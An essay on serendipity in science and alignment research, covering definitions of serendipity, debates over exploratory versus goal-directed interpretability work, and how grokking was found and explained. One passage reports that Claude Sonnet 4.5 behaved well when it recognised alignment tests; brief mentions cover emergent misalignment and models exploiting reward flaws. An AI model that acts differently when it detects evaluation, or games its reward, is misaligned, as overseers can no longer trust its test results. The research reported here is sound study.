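# Serendipitous discoveries in deep learning and alignment research

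## What counts as a serendipitous discovery

A serendipitous discovery is a valuable finding that researchers were not looking for, or reached by an unplanned route, and whose value they recognised. Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots and image generators, has produced a number of them, including several that matter for keeping AI systems safe. One began when a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went on holiday and forgot to stop a small network that was training on arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the network had only memorised its examples before then, but with the extra training it suddenly began to solve problems that were not in its training data. The team named this effect grokking.

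Nobody had planned that result, though the people who got it were following a plan. The lessons we can draw from such a case about choosing research depend partly on how broadly we define "serendipity", and people have defined it in quite different ways since 1754.

### Walpole's word

The English writer and politician Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter to his friend Horace Mann on 28 January 1754. He had found what he took for a sign of an alliance between the Capello and Medici families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms, and he wanted a name for such finds. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". Word Histories' *How Horace Walpole coined 'serendipity'* (2017) reprints the letter and traces the tale to a Venetian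 book of 1557. In Walpole's retelling, one prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently travelled the road, because the grass had been eaten only on the left, where it was worse.

Any traveller could have seen that grass. Coming across it was an accident, because the discoverer was not looking for a mule, but working out what it meant took sagacity. Walpole insisted on the accident, writing that "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description". He was strict enough to call his own find in the book of arms only "almost" of the right kind.

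Later writers used the word less carefully. A Dundee newspaper of 1877 described serendipity as the knack of finding exactly the book or reference one wants, which is nearly the opposite of what Walpole meant. The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) dates the first recorded use of the adjective "serendipitous" to 1943. At about that time the American sociologist Robert K. Merton took up the word, which suited his interest in the unintended consequences of intended actions. In 1948 he described a pattern in which a researcher observes "an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. Copeland (2019), in *On Serendipity in Science*, stresses that Merton thought this experience was fairly common.

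### Yaqub's four types

Ohid Yaqub, a social scientist at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's large archive of notes and clippings on serendipity and built a database of 118 discoveries that somebody had described as serendipitous. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016) sorts them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what sort of problem the result solved.

| Search | What the result solved | Yaqub's name for the type | Example |
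|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | A different problem | Walpolian | Fermentation without cells |
| Targeted | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Vulcanised rubber |
| Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Bushian | Saccharin |
| Untargeted | A problem that arose later | Stephanian | Safety glass |

In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation. He found that a yeast extract with no whole cells could still turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and the study of enzymes grew from this finding. Charles Goodyear, by contrast, found what he was looking for, but by accident. He had spent ten years trying to make rubber that would keep its properties as the temperature changed when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

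The untargeted types are named after Vannevar Bush, who wrote a plan for American science policy in 1945, and Paula Stephan, who wrote of answers to questions nobody has yet asked. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when his sandwich tasted oddly sweet. He went back to the laboratory and tasted everything on his worktable until he found the source. Édouard Bénédictus dropped a glass flask in 1903 and noticed that the pieces held together. A cellulose nitrate solution had dried to a film on the inside. He had no use for this until he learned how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents.

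Goodyear's case is contested. Walpole's rule excludes him, and the chemist Royston Roberts proposed in 1989 to call such finds "pseudoserendipity". Merton, in his private notes, judged Walpole's rule too restrictive for science. Copeland also defends the wider use, because Goodyear was not testing the idea that heat would help when he was at the stove, so the outcome was only obliquely related to his intentions at that moment. The philosopher Telmo Pievani, interviewed by the Swiss magazine Horizons, prefers a scale of how accidental a discovery is. He reserves "strong serendipity" for finding something you did not know you were looking for, and puts the princes' detective work at the least accidental end.

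The definition at the start of this section follows Merton and counts Goodyear's discovery as serendipitous. This is because excluding it would also exclude a whole class of cases in which having a goal helped, which would bias the record towards aimless research before anyone had examined it.

Yaqub points out that the boundaries between the table's categories are not firm. Fahlberg's programme looks untargeted unless one knows that a sugar importer set it up and maintained it. Goodyear belongs in one row if one considers only the moment when the rubber met the stove, when he seems to have had no problem in mind, and in another if one includes the ten years before. The stories also vary in quality. Merton suspected that many were exaggerated or apocryphal, and Yaqub required only that each be plausible. His types therefore help describe the kind of luck a case involved, but they do not show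 how common each kind is.

### Questions to put to each case

Three questions bring out what matters in a case. What were the researchers looking for? What did chance supply? What did they do next?

Researchers' aims are easy to misjudge in hindsight, because a startling result makes the project around it look more open-ended than it was. Chance may also contribute very little to a discovery. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall was trying to grow the stomach bacteria that he suspected of causing ulcers. His laboratory threw out culture plates that showed no growth after 48 hours, and for months nothing grew. Then plates stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and the bacteria grew. Marshall already had his hypothesis and had spent months trying to grow the bacteria, so chance contributed only three more days of incubation, much as it gave the OpenAI team some extra computing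 time.

Copeland argues for asking what happened after an observation, using a story that the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox told in 1958. Two scientists, Thomas and Kellner, independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears flopped after injections of the enzyme papain. The flopping was an anomaly, meaning an observation that conflicts with what the researcher expected, whether it turns out to be a bug or a discovery. Both men thought it worth pursuing, but other work drew Kellner away, and only Thomas went on to learn what papain does to the ear's cartilage. Barber and Fox found no real difference between the original observations. Their list of obstacles to discovery includes shortages of rabbits and time, and fixed ideas about what cartilage is like.

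These questions also distinguish "unplanned" from "undirected", which people tend to confuse. A finding is unplanned if nobody was aiming at it, or if nobody expected to reach it that way. Research is undirected if someone chose it because it looked interesting, with no stated end goal that it must serve. A thoroughly planned project can have an unplanned result. Engineers at Bell Labs who wanted to rid telephones of a hiss helped to create radio astronomy. Researchers also discovered grokking by accident while working on a definite question. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to find out how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers.

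The distinction matters for funding. Bush cited unexpected discoveries to argue that governments should not tie research to specific goals. Yaqub replies that targeted research also produces them, so a long list of such discoveries does not by itself favour either policy. Comparing the policies would require knowing how often each kind of research produces unexpected discoveries and how valuable they are.

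### The machine learning behind the cases

Most of the later cases concern neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many small computing nodes, called units or neurons, in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit with two inputs,

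activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b an adjustable constant, and f might be the rule "replace any negative number with zero". In a network that processes images, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain, units in the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Nobody writes these detectors by hand. They emerge in training, which is why people can be surprised by what they find inside a network they built themselves.

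Training starts from a set of examples, the training data, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The usual method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss L would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a little way downhill:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w).

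The fraction is the slope, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight drops by 0.2. A training run repeats this step for all the weights together, thousands or millions of times.

A low loss on the training data may mean only that the network has memorised it, so researchers hold back some examples as test data, which the network never trains on. MIT Technology Review illustrates the problem, called overfitting, with a wiggly line that passes through every dot on a chart but misses new dots. The usual sign of overfitting is that the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, and researchers would normally stop the run at that point.

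Chatbots are built on large language models, networks that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. This first stage produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers train it to do that through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In a related method, reinforcement learning, the model tries things out and receives a score, called the reward, that is higher for outputs the developers want. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so the model may find unintended ways to score well.

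Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Alignment researchers try to prevent this, and much of their work is training models in particular ways and seeing how they then behave.

Theory only modestly helps researchers predict experimental results in deep learning. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that many in the field compare it to physics at the start of the twentieth century, with a stock of experimental results that nobody fully understands. Anomalies should be common in such a field, but a result is an anomaly only if it contradicts an expectation. Yaqub argues that an event with no contrast to theory is mere chance. The forgotten training run surprised people because they were fairly sure what happens to a network after it overfits.

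### Stories told afterwards

Nobody can call a discovery serendipitous until its value is clear, so every account of one is partly a reconstruction. Copeland warns that hindsight makes a messy process look like a simple sequence with one magic moment. The psychiatrist John Cade, who found that lithium relieves mania, described his discovery as unexpected but also said he had expected his clinical trial to succeed. Some historians reconcile these statements by separating a lucky observation in guinea pigs from a deliberate test in patients. Copeland objects that the guinea pigs' lethargy became a discovery in psychiatry only once the patients had improved.

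Papers written at the time of a discovery can also mislead. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a talk for the BBC, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that scientific papers misrepresent the thinking that led to the work, even when every fact in them is correct. Authors leave out dead ends, and Yaqub suggests that they may also leave out luck, for fear that colleagues will think less of the achievement, while others claim afterwards to have had a hunch all along, which no one can check.

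The discovery of grokking shows both problems. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) propose to study how networks generalise on small arithmetic datasets, report the effect, and mention no accident. Later accounts describe an accident but do not quite match. In Quanta Magazine's version, one team member went on holiday and automatic tests alerted the others. In MIT Technology Review's version, Burda and Edwards left some experiments running for days instead of hours and were surprised when they came back.

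Where accounts conflict, the following sections rank papers from the time of the work above later interviews, because researchers wrote the papers with the data at hand and before knowing which parts would become famous. This rule works well for establishing what a team set out to do, what it measured and when, but it works badly for mishaps. If a paper doesn't mention a forgotten training run, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, and a later interview with a named speaker may be the only source.

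## Three views of what unplanned findings show

People who agree on how a discovery happened can still draw opposite lessons from it. In alignment research, this disagreement became public in December 2025, when a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged colleagues to tie their work to concrete goals. Several researchers replied in defence of curiosity.

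On the *exploration view*, surprising discoveries show that researchers should follow whatever looks strange. On the *goal-directed view*, they show that researchers should pursue a stated goal and stay alert for surprises. On the *inevitability view*, they are poor evidence for either policy, because somebody would soon have made most of them anyway.

### The exploration view

The argument for undirected exploration runs as follows.

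1. In a young field, nobody knows enough to say in advance which questions will matter.
2. Science advances by steps that nobody can predict, and its practical benefits are even harder to predict.
3. A rule that every project must first show what good it will do therefore shuts out many of the projects that would do the most good.
4. Researchers can often tell that something is strange or deep before they can say what use it is.
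5. So researchers in a young field should follow what is strange, without having to name an end that the work serves.

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave, argued for the first of these claims in 2025 in a discussion of emergent misalignment. This is the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave harmfully in general. Jan Betley, one of the discoverers, had explained that his group found it by following up an odd answer from an earlier project. Janus replied that this ought to be a common way to work, because our ability to think up the most interesting questions beforehand is "feeble in the face of sheer complexity". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reprints the exchange.

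Some evidence suggests that Janus was right about foresight. Before publishing, the group gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results with the real ones mixed in, and they rated the real ones highly surprising. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as unexpected. But Janus was talking about questions that arise during research, and people with a plan can follow those up too.

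In a commentary that *Nature* ran alongside that paper in January 2026, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compared machine learning with the study of animal behaviour. The history of that study supports the exploration view. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner mainly tested rats pressing levers for food. He did not think this was a limitation, because he expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and verbal behaviour. Even naturalists who watched animals in the wild considered it bad practice to name primates. Jane Goodall then spent years among wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania and found that they use tools, which people had thought only humans did, and that they wage war on each other. Recording lever presses could not have revealed any of this. Many tests of language models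 are similarly narrow, since researchers decide beforehand what to score and may never look at the rest of what the model does.

Attempts to teach apes language also provide a warning. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they caused great excitement and then failed because the researchers were biased, lacked rigour and never settled what would count as evidence. The paper finds similar faults in research on whether AI systems "scheme", and calls for fewer anecdotes and proper control conditions. The ape researchers had a definite question, however, so their failure is a warning against building on a striking observation before checking it, not against undirected work in particular.

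The classic argument that science is unpredictable comes from *The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He imagines a team of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, they can see what becomes possible each time someone places a piece. A manager who directed every move would limit the team to what one person can see. Nobody knows what the finished picture of nature looks like, so Polanyi wanted each step to be decided by the person most competent to take it.

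He also told a story about how badly experts foresee the uses of science. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when someone asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

Polanyi only partly supports the exploration view. He opposed direction from outside science, but he did not want scientists to wander. He expected them to pick problems that were neither too hard nor too easy for them, and to judge these problems by their profession's standards of plausibility, scientific value and originality. He left the work of industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. He also allowed that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and many alignment researchers believe they are in one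 now.

In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, Ngo objected to its emphasis on a "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work will lead to a good outcome. He argued that it is almost impossible to give one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had worked out the theory, and considering only plans that would succeed within ten years.

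The last claim is that people can recognise what is worth exploring. David Bau, who runs a laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI models, answered Nanda at a workshop with the story of Galileo. In Bau's telling (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025), Galileo heard of the Dutch spyglass in 1609, built his own and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he showed that it could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

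A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added a passage about Galileo's interest in Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Ngo also wants curiosity to aim at deep truths, in his case about intelligence. Both oppose making researchers promise a practical result, but neither recommends choosing topics at random.

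Critics reply that a few famous successes prove little, because hardly anyone writes up the months that led nowhere. Google DeepMind warns that curious researchers get lost in "rabbit holes", and that a problem can be satisfying to work on without being important. Defenders of exploration can accept that most such work fails if the rare successes are large enough. In an invented example, 99 out of 100 exploratory projects produce nothing and one produces something worth 1,000 units, while 100 goal-directed projects produce 5 units each. Exploration then yields 1,000 units in total and goal-directed work yields 500. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the most important insights may well be distributed like this, but neither side offered figures to show whether they are.

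### The goal-directed view

The rival argument, for attentive goal-directed work, gives curiosity a smaller role.

1. The surprises that proved valuable came to people who had a question, a baseline for comparison and a stake in the answer.
2. Researchers fool themselves easily, and an interesting idea may be neither true nor important, so they need objective tests.
3. There may be little time left to make advanced AI safe, so work that pays off within a few years is worth more.
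4. People who pursue a goal can still set aside time for the anomalies they meet.
5. So researchers should begin with a goal, look out for surprises, and drop a surprise if they cannot show within a fixed time that it matters.

The DeepMind team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior from its weights and activations. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. Now it starts with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal on the way to making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turn out well. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task that researchers can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince you that you were closer to the North Star.

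The team's main example began with an anomaly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt that described a test with those on a prompt that described a real user:

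v = a(test) − a(real).

When the team subtracted v from the activations while the model was working, the model was less likely to treat its situation as a test, and misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. DeepMind's researchers say v might itself contain some concept connected with misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour, though they do not think it did. The case fits the goal-directed view well. A score of zero looked suspicious because Anthropic had expectations about what its tests should show, and somebody had to decide whether the model was safe to release.

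The team's warning about self-deception comes from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for rewriting a network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature means something to a person. The team measured progress by how accurately the method reconstructed the activations. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, told an audience that he had not learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more when it started asking what the method could do. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the researcher already had in mind.

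This programme still lets researchers follow their curiosity, within limits. They start in a setting where they are likely to find something important, such as real cases of deception by models that people use. They then explore freely for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a task that would show the insight is real. They may choose this task after the fact, and correctly predicting what some change to the model will do is enough. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the period, but only once.

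Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, worked roughly in this way. While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up, they stumbled on features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing being discussed. Altering these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or reply "I don't know" to simple questions. Their goal had led them to look in the right place, and the intervention showed that the features affected the model's behavior.

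The choice of setting can also exclude findings such as grokking, which turned up in a tiny network. Google DeepMind does not count tiny networks among its promising settings, because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced models, and it asks more of anyone who wants to study them.

The mathematician Richard Hamming came to similar conclusions about goals after 30 years at Bell Labs, long before large language models. In *You And Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalls asking the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they were not working on them. He considered a problem important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel and antigravity. He thought that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. Luck, in his view, determines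 which discovery such a person makes, but not whether they make one. He was describing what Louis Pasteur called the prepared mind, meaning the knowledge, expectations and habits that let a researcher see that an odd result matters.

Hamming also left room for exploration. He reserved Friday afternoons for "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science, and he complained that famous scientists stop planting the little acorns that grow into oaks. In what appears to be a later version of the talk, quoted on a blog by Michael He, he advises working on small things that might grow, not just random ones. He also noticed that people who kept their office doors open got less done but chose better problems. These views rest on his impressions of colleagues and on biographies he had read, and he admitted that he could not prove what caused what.

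Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) a few days after the DeepMind post. He still wants to understand neural networks completely, and he calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs". But he argues that a field also needs good feedback, and that his programme has it. Researchers can test whether they have found a circuit, the small part of a network that produces some behaviour, by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 the known circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. By training networks to have few connections, Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

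Gao accepts the slower route because AGI will probably look very different from current models, and a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. He and Nanda both want a goal and a way to measure progress, so Gao's post does not defend undirected work. They disagree about how distant the goal should be.

Lindsey's way of working is harder to explain on the goal-directed view. According to Google DeepMind, his team takes an interesting question or behaviour and plays with the model until they understand it. The team likes objective tasks as a final check but doesn't find them much help before then. Even the work on Sonnet 4.5 started with somebody wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two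 without a clear aim. Then the researchers noticed that the main direction in which their data varied seemed to correspond to the model's character as an assistant. This gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks at the start.

The team replies that Lindsey's group has excellent taste and early access to new models, which offer plenty to discover by chance, and that most researchers cannot count on either advantage. The team wants some of the field to follow curiosity alone, but it suspects that too many people already do because they enjoy it, so it thinks the next researcher should move towards concrete goals. This is a guess about how people spend their time, and the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering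 is overcrowded.

People pursuing a measurable goal may work so hard to raise the score that they lose sight of what it was supposed to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a test but misses real deception because it catches only open admissions of lying. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's change of direction, singles out this risk. The more hostile *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the attempt to judge interpretability by its effect on such tasks "quietly broken".

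The argument about method rests on a disagreement about risk. Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, answered Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest, incremental approaches, and that in alignment these can reduce the danger substantially. Ngo doubted that anyone could tell whether most such work helps or harms, and he had more trust in research aimed at understanding something fundamental. Another commenter challenged him by asking whether open-ended curiosity was what had produced dangerous AI. Someone who agrees with Shah has good reason to want results soon, while someone who agrees with Ngo may think quick results are worth little.

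### The inevitability view

A third argument makes the choice between these policies seem less important.

1. A discovery comes within reach once the necessary tools, models and ideas exist, and many researchers get these at about the same time.
2. When many people use the same tools, somebody will soon come across what another person missed.
3. So one person's luck mostly settles who makes a discovery, and seldom whether anyone makes it.
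4. So stories about individual discoverers say little about how to allocate research effort.

Some of the evidence comes from people who hold other views. Hamming was developing coding theory while he shared an office with Claude Shannon, who was creating information theory. Hamming found it suspicious that both happened in the same place at the same time. "It was in the atmosphere", he said. He also repeated a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had collected data that would have revealed nuclear fission, but were too busy building equipment to analyse it before Europeans discovered fission. Bau notes that word of the telescope crossed Europe within months of a Dutch spectacle-maker's patent application in 1608.

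But even a short delay in a discovery may be too long. Hamming thought it lucky that the fission experiment happened when it did, because it started American work on the atomic bomb. In AI safety, it could matter a great deal whether researchers find a fault before or after a company releases the model. Someone who holds the inevitability view can accept this and still say that, if the aim is speed, funders will gain more by giving more people access to new models and tools than by trying to pick those who will be lucky.

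### Four questions of fact

These views differ on values and on how much time is left, but they also imply different things about the past, which readers can check against the record.

| Question | Exploration view | Goal-directed view | Inevitability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What were the finders doing? | Following something odd, with no end it had to serve | Pursuing a stated question, with a baseline that exposed the oddity | Using a new tool or model early, for whatever reason |
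| What turned the oddity into a result? | Freedom to leave the plan and keep looking | Controls, tests and a reason to think the oddity mattered | Ordinary methods that many others also had |
| Would others soon have found it? | Often not, because few people look where no goal points | Yes, if they had the same question; otherwise they would have passed it by | Usually yes |
| How common are such findings for the effort spent? | Rare, but valuable enough to repay the failures and beat goal-directed work | At least as much value per hour from goal-directed work | In line with the number of researchers and new tools, whatever their aims |

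Researchers can switch between pursuing a goal and exploring in the middle of a project. Betley's group had a definite question when it trained its model to write insecure code, but it had no plan to study broad misalignment until it saw the odd answer. Defenders of goals can cite the original question, and defenders of exploration can cite the unplanned study that followed. What the researchers had to give up helps decide between the two views. If they left their stated aim for weeks and could not have told a funder why, the finding supports the exploration view. If they ran a quick check that the original question suggested, it fits the goal-directed view.

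Studying people who saw an oddity and got nowhere helps show what turned it into a result for others. Kellner, who noticed the floppy rabbit ears and went back to his other work, lacked the freedom that defenders of exploration care about. Others may have had plenty of time but no baseline for telling that what they saw was unusual.

Whether others would soon have made a discovery cannot be observed, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is independent reports from about the same time, and near misses are also useful. A rush of similar papers afterwards is much weaker evidence, because by then researchers knew from the first publication where to look.

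The hardest question is how common such findings are, because answering it requires counting the projects that found nothing. A fair comparison also requires estimating the value of each finding, which depends partly on what others would have done. If a second group would have made the same discovery six months later, the first group should be credited only with the value of having it six months earlier.

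## Grokking and the training run that was not stopped

All the published accounts of grokking's discovery say that someone at OpenAI let a training run go on far too long, but they differ on who that was and who noticed the result.

The closest thing to a first-hand account is a remark by Alethea Power, who led the team. At a San Francisco conference in September 2022, eight months after the paper came out, Power said, "And then one day, we got lucky. And by lucky, I mean forgetful." Quanta Magazine, which quotes the remark, reports that automatic tests alerted the others while a colleague, whom it does not name, was on vacation. In MIT Technology Review's version, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards found the result themselves when they came back, then brought in colleagues to study it. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* mentions an accident but gives no names.

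Burda or Edwards may have been the colleague on vacation. If so, the accounts disagree only about who saw the result first. In every account, the team was already investigating a question about arithmetic, and somebody was still measuring accuracy on unseen sums when the training run went on longer than planned.

The 2022 paper does not mention the accident, and its best-known graph comes from a deliberately long run. Power and colleagues extended it to a million steps, ten times their usual limit, and switched off a setting that speeds up generalisation, to emphasise how late generalisation can come. The evidence for grokking therefore does not depend on anyone's recollection of the accident.

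### The experiment

Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, so 96 + 2 = 1. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 additions. The team chose some of these at random as training data and tested the network on the rest. It represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the task was like filling in the blanks of a sudoku. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

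The famous graph shows a network trained on half of the equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen equations stayed close to chance, about 1 in 97, until around step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The test loss also rose until around step 100,000, which would normally be a reason to stop training.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the team trained networks on roughly 25–30% of the equations in a related task about reordering five objects, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points makes training five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on training and test equations rose more or less together.

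The setting that the team switched off for its graph was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (the usual update),

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With the team's normal values, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each weight loses 0.1% of its size per step unless the usual update restores it. This favours solutions that work with small weights. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the other methods they tried.

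### Adding by rotation

Power and colleagues also plotted the weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers lay in a circle, but they did not work out how the network used it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did so in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a simpler, one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, had noticed that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased.

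The network turns each number into a position on a circle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, it uses the angle w = 2πk/P and represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position that a + b would have on the circle. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

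score(c) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b after wrapping round the clock.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, the angle w is 360°/5 = 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°.

- For 3, the cosine is −0.809 and the sine −0.588.
- For 4, the cosine is 0.309 and the sine −0.951.
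- The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809.
- The second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588.

That is the point at 144°. The five candidates then score as follows.

| Candidate c | Its angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 144° | 1.000 |
| 3 | 216° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 288° | −0.809 |

The winner is 2, which is right, since 7 is one full turn of 5 plus 2.

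One frequency is enough for a clock with five hours, but with 113 hours the positions are so close together that some wrong answer would always score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network added up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

The team checked this by editing the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

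Ziming Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained many networks on the same problem and found that some learned a second method, which the team calls the "pizza" algorithm because it bisects the angle between two slices. According to Quanta Magazine, the two methods and their variants made up about 40% of the algorithms the networks learned, and the team could not decipher the rest.

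### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training, using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memory. An epoch below is one pass through the training data.

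| Epochs | What happened inside | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorised its examples | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric method formed, and the network relied on it more and more | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution | Fell suddenly |

The general method was in place well before the test results improved. They stayed poor because the remnants of memorisation were still interfering.

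This matters for safety because developers largely judge what a model can do from its behaviour. Hattie Zhou, a researcher who was not involved in the OpenAI work, asked in MIT Technology Review whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning. Nanda and colleagues worried about harmful behaviour that appears abruptly. They cite a finding that making a model as little as 30% larger can make it start exploiting flaws in its reward. If a dangerous ability developed as modular addition did here, test results could look reassuring until it suddenly appeared, but a measurement inside the network might give thousands of training steps' warning.

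However, the team could build its measures only after reverse-engineering a trained network and finding the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as the typical procedure and calls grokking the setting where it has worked most completely. To build such a measure for a dangerous ability, researchers would first need a model that had the ability. The measure might then help with the next model, if that model learned the ability in the same way. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

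Irina Rish's group at the University of Montréal looked for a way to predict grokking without knowing the algorithm the network learns. Communications of the ACM reports that the training loss tended to oscillate early in runs that later grokked. Rish suggests saving computing time by stopping runs that lack these oscillations.

### Why the delay happens

Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that two circuits compete inside the network. The network learns the memorising circuit quickly, but that circuit needs larger weights with every example it stores. The general circuit takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. They predicted two effects that nobody had reported and then observed both. A network that has grokked can stop generalising if it continues training on too little data, and a network trained on an in-between amount of data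 may generalise only partly. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the original graph.

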